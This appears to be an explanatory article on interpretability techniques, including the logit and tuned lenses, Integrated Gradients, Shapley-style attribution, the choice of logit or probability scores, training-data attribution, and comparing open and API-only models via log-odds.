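In *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens and tried it mainly on GPT-2 XL. At early layers the top token was often nonsense or a word of roughly the right type, but the predictions usually came close to the final one well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" at some layers before the correct "oregressive". The method may work because every layer adds to the same vector and weight decay tends to spread a change over many layers.

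nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what is going on. One prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it as far as "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low in the lens until the very last layers. Earlier layers presumably helped to prepare the copying, and the lens showed little sign of it.

The lens also works poorly on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens. They averaged each token's probability over many texts, and at most layers the KL divergence between the lens's averages and the final layer's was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs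 of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects each layer by replacing $h^{(l)}$ with $A_l h^{(l)} + b_l$ before the final steps. They trained the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final output. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better in all the models they tested.

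However, the probabilities that a fitted lens gives for tokens at a middle layer depend on the text used to fit the lens as well as on the model. He, Shen and colleagues (*Sparse Readout Prism*, 2026) fitted lenses of a related kind on English and on Chinese text, then applied them to the same internal states. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, and the Chinese lens gave the city's Chinese name. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. For lenses fitted on different texts in the same language, the figure was 1% to 10%.

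### Averaging the slope along a path

A gradient measured at a single point can miss an effect completely if the score has already levelled off there, which is also a problem for gradient approximations to patching. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging it along a straight line instead. The line runs from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image or a row of zero embeddings, to the actual input $x$. For a score $F$, the share of input $i$ is

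$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This is the change in the input multiplied by the average slope along the line. The shares add up to the total change in the score, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

If the score is linear, the slope is constant, so averaging it changes nothing. Each component's share of a logit difference is the same as in direct logit attribution if the inputs are the vectors that components add to the residual stream, the baseline is zero and the divisor in the final normalisation is fixed.

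For a probability, the slope varies along the line, but the shares still add up to the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues defined their method for scores between 0 and 1, which include probabilities.

### A share of the probability for each layer

IG-Lens applies this idea to a path through the model's own internal states. The path starts at an average state, passes through the residual stream after each chosen layer, and ends at the final one. The score $F(h)$ is the probability of the target token according to the logit lens. Each layer gets credit for the segment that ends at it:

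$$\text{share}_j = \int_0^1 \nabla F \cdot (h_j - h_{j-1})\,d\alpha = F(h_j) - F(h_{j-1})$$

The second equality holds because integrating a function's slope along a path gives the function's change from one end to the other. Integrated Gradients usually divides that change among several inputs, but here the whole segment belongs to one layer, so the layer's share is the logit-lens probability after it minus the probability after the previous chosen layer. The default version of IG-Lens doesn't compute gradients. It adds up the changes in probability over small steps along each segment, and the intermediate values cancel.

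In Duc Anh Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers "What is the capital of Vietnam?" with "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The tokeniser splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi". The table gives the shares for four of the answer's tokens. The layer 16 values are calculated from the totals.

| Token | Up to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
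| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

The lens makes "capital" readable by layer 12, but most of the probability of "anoi" appears only in the last layer. The negative share means the probability of "capital" fell at layer 14 before recovering.

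Equal shares can come from different changes in the logits. Layers 14 and 15 have almost the same share of "anoi", but its log-odds rose by about 1.9 nats at layer 14 and only 0.9 at layer 15. Similarly, the small dip for "capital" is a fall of about 2.5 nats.

These shares are differences between logit-lens readings, so they have the same bias that Duc Anh Nguyen criticises in the logit lens. They also depend on which layers the researcher includes. If layer 14 were left out, its share would go to layer 15. The score also skips all later layers, so it leaves out what a layer contributes through them. Nguyen acknowledges this omission and recommends other methods for measuring a layer's total effect.

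The shares add up to the change in probability, to within rounding error, whether the program uses 4 steps per segment or 64. This confirms that the program works, but the sum would be exact for any score that can be read at every layer, including a logit or a log probability. Duc Anh Nguyen proposes a causal test of whether the shares reflect how the model produces its answer. The test is to disable the layer at which a prediction first becomes readable and check whether the probability falls more than it does when other layers are disabled. The paper reports no results for this test.

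### Counting a component first or last

Subtracting successive readings credits each layer with the change in probability when its output is added to that of the earlier layers. An example shows how much the credit depends on the order. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the first starts with log-odds of −4, or a probability of 0.018. One component adds 2 to the log-odds and another adds 4, which brings the probability to 0.881. The table shows four ways to divide the increase of 0.863.

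| Rule | Component that adds 2 | Component that adds 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the smaller one first | 0.101 | 0.762 |
| Count the larger one first | 0.381 | 0.482 |
| Average over both orders | 0.241 | 0.622 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.288 | 0.575 |

Every row adds up to 0.863, but the larger component gets between 1.3 and 7.5 times as much as the smaller one. On the log-odds scale, all four rules give 2 and 4.

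A component's average contribution over all possible orders is called its Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide an attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values, averaging over their six possible orders. Shapley values add up to the total and treat interchangeable components equally, but the average can hide a wide spread. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses them to work out how much of a signal in a model's activations could be explained by each of four simpler measures, such as the model's confidence. Across the 24 orders, the share for confidence ranged from −2% to 26%, although the four measures together always explained about 67%.

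Integrated Gradients also gives shares that add up to the total and treats interchangeable inputs equally, but its shares can differ from Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because that input stays smaller as both rise together along a straight line. The Shapley value gives each input half, because whichever rises second produces the whole change, and each rises second in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective".

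They do prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But Shapley values average over several paths, so the proof doesn't exclude them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a similar point about several such proofs, all of which fix the type of attribution and the path in advance.

The fixed order of a model's layers doesn't settle the question, because the softmax that produces the output runs only once, after every layer has added its part. In the example, suppose the smaller component is in layer 3 and the larger in layer 10. Swapping what they add would leave the final sum and the output unchanged, but the smaller contribution's share would rise from 0.10 to 0.38. Layer order also can't rank heads within a layer, because they work in parallel. And it gives larger shares to layers that happen to write while the probability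 is on the steep part of its curve.

Layer order does suit the narrower question of when a prediction becomes readable, which is what IG-Lens is meant to measure. The developer in the opening example has a different question and may not need shares at all. If the developer wants to know how far the probability would fall without one component, with the others unchanged, the right figure is the one for that component counted last, which is 0.38 for the smaller component and 0.76 for the larger. Both figures are well defined, even though they add up to more than the whole probability.

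### Three scores, three rankings of the prompt

Giang Nguyen tested how much the choice of score affects which input tokens seem important, using OLMoE-1B-7B and 120 factual questions from the public dataset Natural Questions Open. For each token of the model's answers, Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero embeddings, to divide up the token's logit, log probability and probability. The table compares the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings.

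| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

These are large differences for three measures of the same token. Holding the model's own earlier words fixed, so that only the prompt could receive credit, changed the rankings by a similar amount (a correlation of 0.63).

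The gradients partly explain the disagreement. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of token $s$'s logit with respect to the input. The gradient of the target token's logit is simply $g_t$. The log probability is the logit minus the log normaliser, whose gradient is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by probability. So

$$\nabla \log P(t) = g_t - \sum_s P(s)\,g_s$$

Since the derivative of $\log P$ is the derivative of $P$ divided by $P$, the gradient of the probability is

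$$\nabla P(t) = P(t)\Big[g_t - \sum_s P(s)\,g_s\Big]$$

Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.5. One word in the prompt raises every token's logit at a rate of 2, and another raises only Mary's logit, at a rate of 1. The first word has the larger effect on Mary's logit, but it has no effect on Mary's log probability or probability. The second word raises the log probability at a rate of 0.5 and the probability at a rate of 0.25.

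*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this problem in an image classifier. The researchers altered the network to add the same amount to every logit, with the amount depending on the activity in one corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities did not change, but maps of which parts of the image affected a raw logit became badly distorted. Maps for the probability stayed the same, as would maps for a logit difference.

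The bracket in the last two formulas is closely related to logit differences. It equals the sum of $P(s)(g_t - g_s)$ over all the other tokens, so each difference is weighted by the other token's probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the matching result for Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions responsible for a classification. The map for the target's probability combines the differences between the target's logit map and the other classes' logit maps, which can remove regions that belong to another class.

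At any single input, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log probability multiplied by $P(t)$. This factor is the same for every feature of the input, so scores computed from the two gradients at that input must rank the features identically. Yet the Integrated Gradients scores for probability and log probability had the lowest correlation in Nguyen's experiment. The disagreement must arise because $P(t)$ changes along the path. Integrated Gradients weights the log probability gradients equally at every point on the path, but when it is applied to probability, it also weights them by $P(t)$.

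Suppose word A alone raises the log probability from −6 to −3 in the first half of the path, and word B alone raises it from −3 to −0.1 in the second half. This can happen if the network's response to A levels off just as its response to B begins.

| Word | Share of log probability | Share of probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.047 |
| B | 2.9 | 0.855 |

The two words contribute almost equally to the token's log probability, but B gets nearly all the credit for its probability because B takes effect when the token is already fairly likely. The intermediate points on the path mix a real prompt with zeros, and the model never receives such mixtures in normal use. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the model responds to artificial inputs.

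Some of the measured disagreement may be numerical error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs. The router's choices can switch suddenly along the path, and gradients don't capture the jumps. On 60 of the questions, the median gap between the sum of the shares and the actual change in the logit was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With 200 steps, freezing the router's choices reduced the gap to 17%. The model also ran in bfloat16, which adds rounding error. Repeating each ranking with a different number of steps would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the scores themselves.

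Even so, for 91% of the answer tokens tested, deleting the tokens that ranked highest for the logit lowered it faster than deleting tokens in random order, so the rankings were not just noise. Nguyen argues that each ranking should be tested against the score it was meant to explain. Such a test can show whether a ranking works for probability, but not whether probability was the right score to explain.

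Researchers who study image classifiers disagree about which score works best with methods of this kind. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities when a method averages gradients along a path, because the averaging avoids the nearly flat slopes that make probabilities unreliable at a single point. It also suggests log probability as an alternative. But methods that integrate gradients did better with logits in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024).

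### Tracing an answer to its training data

Gradients can also link an answer to the training documents that influenced it. In the simplest version, a researcher calculates the gradients of the loss on the answer and the loss on each document with respect to the model's weights. If the answer's gradient and a document's gradient point in similar directions, training on that document should have made the answer more likely. Researchers normally use cross-entropy loss, the negative log probability of the correct token. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the negative log-odds of the correct token against all the others combined.

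If the log-odds are $\ell = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\ell})$. Its derivative with respect to $\ell$ is $-(1-P)$, so

$$\nabla(-\log P) = (1 - P)\,\nabla(-\ell)$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is scaled by one minus the token's probability, so it shrinks as the model becomes confident. This factor is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. Using log-odds removes it.

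The answer's factor would be the same for every document, so it wouldn't affect their ranking. But each token in a document has its own factor. Cross-entropy can therefore give little weight to the words that state the fact, if the model already predicts them well, and more weight to incidental words that it still predicts poorly.

To test this, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each one. Some facts were functions that always return the same value, and others were rules for sorting objects, for instance by whether they were torn. They measured recall, the share of a fact's $N$ source documents that ranked in the top $N$. The table gives the results for the simplest method on the function task, with 50 documents per fact and an equal number of misleading documents that imitated the wording of the questions.

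| Document score | Cross-entropy | Negative log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Average over the ten highest-scoring tokens | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Neither change was enough alone, but together they found every source document. Across six methods and all the tasks, the combination raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. For one sorting rule, switching to log-odds moved a source document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. The highest-scoring tokens had mostly been object names, but now they were more often the words that gave the outcome.

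Yu and colleagues also tested real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. If the ranking is good, the model should lose the facts. For an established method called TRAK, switching to log-odds increased the largest drop in accuracy from 8% to 40%. TRAK already calculated gradients of the log-odds but then multiplied by roughly $1 - P$ to return to cross-entropy, so Yu and colleagues left out the multiplication.

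Training minimised cross-entropy, so the small gradient of that loss on a well-learned token correctly indicates that one more training step on the token would hardly change the model. But the researcher wants to know what the model would have learned without the document. A token that is easy to predict at the end of training may have been hard at the start, and the model may have learned a lot from it, which could explain why log-odds worked better.

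The experiments covered only single-token answers. Researchers would also have to choose how many tokens to keep without knowing which documents are the right ones. On the invented facts, an ordinary keyword search also performed well, because the documents and questions shared distinctive terms.

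## Comparing open models with closed ones through log probabilities

Researchers need a model's internal activations to split its logits among components or to patch activations from one run into another. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the weights and activations of their commercial models private. Outsiders use these models through an application programming interface (API), which takes a prompt and returns text, sometimes with the log probabilities of a few likely tokens. A researcher might instead study an open model and hope that the findings carry over to a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues tested how far such findings carry over by comparing log-odds, which researchers can measure in both kinds of model.

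### What a short list of log probabilities contains

Suppose an API returns log probabilities of −0.35 for "true" and −1.35 for "false". Each is a logit minus the log normaliser, which the API doesn't return. The same log probabilities result from logits of 11.65 and 10.65 if the log normaliser is 12, and from logits of 19.65 and 18.65 if it is 20.

With log probabilities for every token, a researcher could subtract their mean to recover each logit relative to the average logit, but could not determine the log normaliser. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands are too few for this, because the average depends mostly on the missing tokens.

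The difference between the two listed values is 1 whatever the log normaliser is, and it equals the logit difference, apart from rounding. It can also stay the same when a company changes the list. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user suspects that OpenAI hides special tokens by running a separate softmax for the log probabilities it reports. Leaving tokens out of that softmax would shift all the remaining log probabilities by the same amount, so their differences would not change.

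### Removing one sentence at a time

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models:

- four Llama models (3.1-8B, 3.1-70B, 3.3-70B and Llama 4 Maverick)
- four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters
- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1
- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

They ran the Qwen models and the smallest Llama themselves. They reached the other six through APIs, including the three larger Llamas, whose weights are public.

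The main experiment used the sentence deletions from their test of the rescaling term. Each prompt contained an instruction, a passage and a true-or-false question from a dataset called BoolQ. With $\ell$ for the log-odds of "true" against "false", the effect of sentence $i$ in prompt $x$ is

$$\Delta \ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without } i)$$

Suppose a passage states that a museum charges for entry, and a model is asked whether entry is free. With that sentence, the API returns log probabilities of −4.02 for "true" and −0.02 for "false", so the log-odds are −4. Without it, the values are −0.35 and −1.35, so the log-odds are 1. The sentence therefore lowers the log-odds by 5. The two prompts have different log normalisers, but each cancels when we subtract one log probability from the other within the same prompt.

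For every pair of models, the researchers then calculated two squared correlations, one between the models' log-odds over all 3,270 prompts and one between the effects of 27,516 removals. A squared correlation of 1 means one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The table gives the medians over all 55 pairs, with results from three other datasets.

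| Dataset | Task | Predictions | Effects of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer true or false about a passage | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| WinoGrande | Choose which of two options fills a blank | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI (three rounds) | Decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 0.44 to 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| RACE | Choose one of four answers about a passage | 0.791 | 0.334 |

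ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so their figures come from a generalisation of the squared correlation and are not directly comparable with the others.

On BoolQ, all 55 pairs of models agreed more closely on predictions than on effects. The two 70-billion-parameter Llamas were the most alike, with agreement of 0.956 on predictions and 0.826 on effects. Median agreement between models the researchers ran themselves and models behind an API was 0.669 on predictions and 0.404 on effects. Agreement on effects fell to 0.168 when the researchers removed single words instead of sentences.

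Random variation explains very little of the disagreement. Hosted models can give slightly different log probabilities for the same prompt, but repeated runs showed that if this noise were the only source of disagreement, the squared correlation for any pair would be at least 0.913.

Some of the agreement comes from the layout of the prompts. Removing the question, for instance, moves most models away from their original answer. To measure this, the researchers shuffled one model's effects among segments with the same role and position, taken from prompts that had the same right answer and the same answer from each model. The shuffled effects still had a squared correlation of 0.175 with the other model's. For passage sentences alone, shuffling reduced the squared correlation from 0.404 to 0.017, so the agreement on those sentences depends on their content.

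### Agreement on the answer or on confidence

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 suggests that models often agree on an answer for different reasons, but the two figures are not on a common scale. Suppose two models' log-odds average 5 when the right answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", and vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. Within either group of prompts, the two models' log-odds are uncorrelated. But over equal numbers of both, the squared correlation is 0.74, only because both models usually get the answer right.

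The effects of removal are less prone to this problem. Each is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the gap between "true" and "false" prompts cancels. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within groups of prompts.

| BoolQ prompts | Predictions | Effects of removal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
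| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Holding the correct answer fixed removes most of the gap. When both models also answer correctly, the order reverses, and they agree more on which sentences matter than on confidence. The last two rows need some caution, because keeping only log-odds on the correct side of zero narrows their range, which can itself lower a correlation.

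Agreement on predictions is still useful for choosing an open model. Pairs of models that agreed more on predictions nearly always agreed more on effects (the rank correlation was 0.94). But high agreement on predictions doesn't show that an explanation of one model also applies to the other.

### When an open model explains a closed one

The averages hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage had the largest effect on GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. The same sentence had the largest effect on both models for 82% of the prompts in the top third, compared with 47% of the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched GPT-4o on 63% of the top third, and choosing at random would have matched it on 29%. The results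 were similar for the other five models accessed through APIs.

Qwen's top sentence matched the hosted models' slightly less often on the prompts where Qwen was most confident (a median of 57%, against 61% for the rest), so its confidence could not replace this ranking. A model can be confident without relying on any one sentence, especially when the answer is "false" because the passage never mentions something.

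Qwen was also a poor guide to mistakes it did not share. When a hosted model gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the right one, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even in Qwen's top third. They matched 66% to 80% of the time when both gave the same wrong answer. This is a serious limitation for auditors, who often want to explain the mistakes that other models don't make.

Similar internals are not enough to justify the comparison either. Average attention weights agreed closely among the five models the researchers ran themselves, with a median squared correlation of 0.904, but one model's attention weights explained almost none of the variation in another model's effects (0.002). Attention weights can't be negative, so at best they could indicate the size of an effect, not its sign. They explained about 20% of the variation in size.

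Log-odds are a dot product, which lets researchers look at this more closely. If removing a sentence changes the normalised residual stream by $\Delta z$, which already includes any rescaling by the final normalisation, and $v$ is the direction that separates "true" from "false", then

$$\Delta \ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \|\Delta z\| \, \|v\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta z$ and $v$. The models agreed well on the length of the change (0.843) but poorly on the cosine (0.201). Much of the agreement on length came from the instructions, whose removal changes every model's residual stream a lot and its answer very little. For passage sentences alone, agreement on length fell to 0.599. The length in an open model then explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's effects, so it gives some indication of how much a sentence matters, but not of which answer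 the sentence favours.

All these results come from removing text. When the researchers instead replaced the instructions with ten alternative versions on part of ANLI, the shifts in log-odds had an average squared correlation of only 0.092 between models.

### Differences in scale, missing tokens and spelling

GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ went above 30 and below -30, while Llama 3.1-8B's stayed between -10 and 10, so Chlenski and colleagues correlated the models' log-odds instead of checking whether they were equal. If one model's log-odds are always three times another's, the squared correlation is 1, even though log-odds of 1 and 3 correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95. The relative effects of different sentences would be the same in both models, but a researcher could not use an effect of 2 nats in one as an estimate of the effect in the other.

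Instruction tuning also matters. In Qwen 2.5 models that Alibaba tuned to follow instructions, the typical log-odds for "true" and "false" prompts moved further apart as the models got larger. In the untuned versions, both stayed near zero at every size, so an untuned model would probably be a poor stand-in for a commercial one.

Missing tokens are a harder problem, because the APIs returned only the 19 most likely tokens, and a model that is almost certain of "true" may not have "false" among them. The missing token can't be more likely than the last one on the list, which puts a lower limit on the log-odds but doesn't give their value. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the answer scores were missing on BoolQ, and between 13.5% and 51.0% on ANLI.

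For BoolQ, Chlenski and colleagues left out any removal for which either model lacked a score. In pairs that included GPT-4.1, this typically excluded a quarter of the removals, the ones where a hosted model was most confident. Filling the gaps with an extreme value was worse because it lowered the median agreement on effects between open and hosted models from 0.404 to 0.165. For GPT-4.1, the 15% of effects that relied on filled-in values accounted for 81% of the variance. The researchers did fill in missing scores for ANLI and RACE, so the exact figures for hosted models on those datasets are less reliable.

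Tokenisers also divide text differently, and models may assign more probability to different spellings of the same answer. For BoolQ, the researchers therefore added up the probabilities of nine variants of each answer, combining three capitalisation patterns with three prefixes (none, a space or an underscore). As with other sets of answer words, the resulting log-odds are no longer exactly linear in the residual stream, but here they correlated closely with the single-token log-odds. Longer answers are harder to score, so for ANLI the researchers used the tokens "ent" and "contr" to stand for "entailment" and "contradiction".

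A company can change a hosted model but keep the model's name. Gemini gave identical results in five repeated runs, but the effects measured on it correlated at only 0.925 with those measured about two months earlier.

### Which companies return log probabilities

Chlenski and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family because neither gave users any log probabilities. That now seems too broad a claim about the GPT-5 family. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that requesting log probabilities from the original GPT-5 models produces an error saying that reasoning models don't support them. But they got log probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, at least with reasoning switched off. Requests for more than one or a few alternative tokens often failed, although one user later got a list of 20 from GPT-5.4.

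OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* still describes an option to request log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but it warns that support for its settings varies, particularly among newer reasoning models. If the token the model chose is outside the top 20, the API reports its log probability as −9999. A program that treated this as a real measurement would calculate log-odds of nearly 10,000 nats.

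The newest models may be harder to study this way. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, users can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though they can in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Even if a company returned log probabilities for an answer that follows reasoning, those values would depend on the reasoning text as well as the prompt. Removing a sentence from the prompt could change the reasoning, so a single comparison would no longer isolate the sentence's direct effect on the answer.

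Google offered log probabilities for earlier Gemini models but has withdrawn them from newer ones. Dong (2025) announced them for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. More recently, J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. According to the reply, this was intended and applied to all 3.x models.

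OpenAI plans to shut down the two GPT models in the study, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in its API on 14 January 2027. After that, outside researchers will no longer be able to repeat that part of the comparison through the API.
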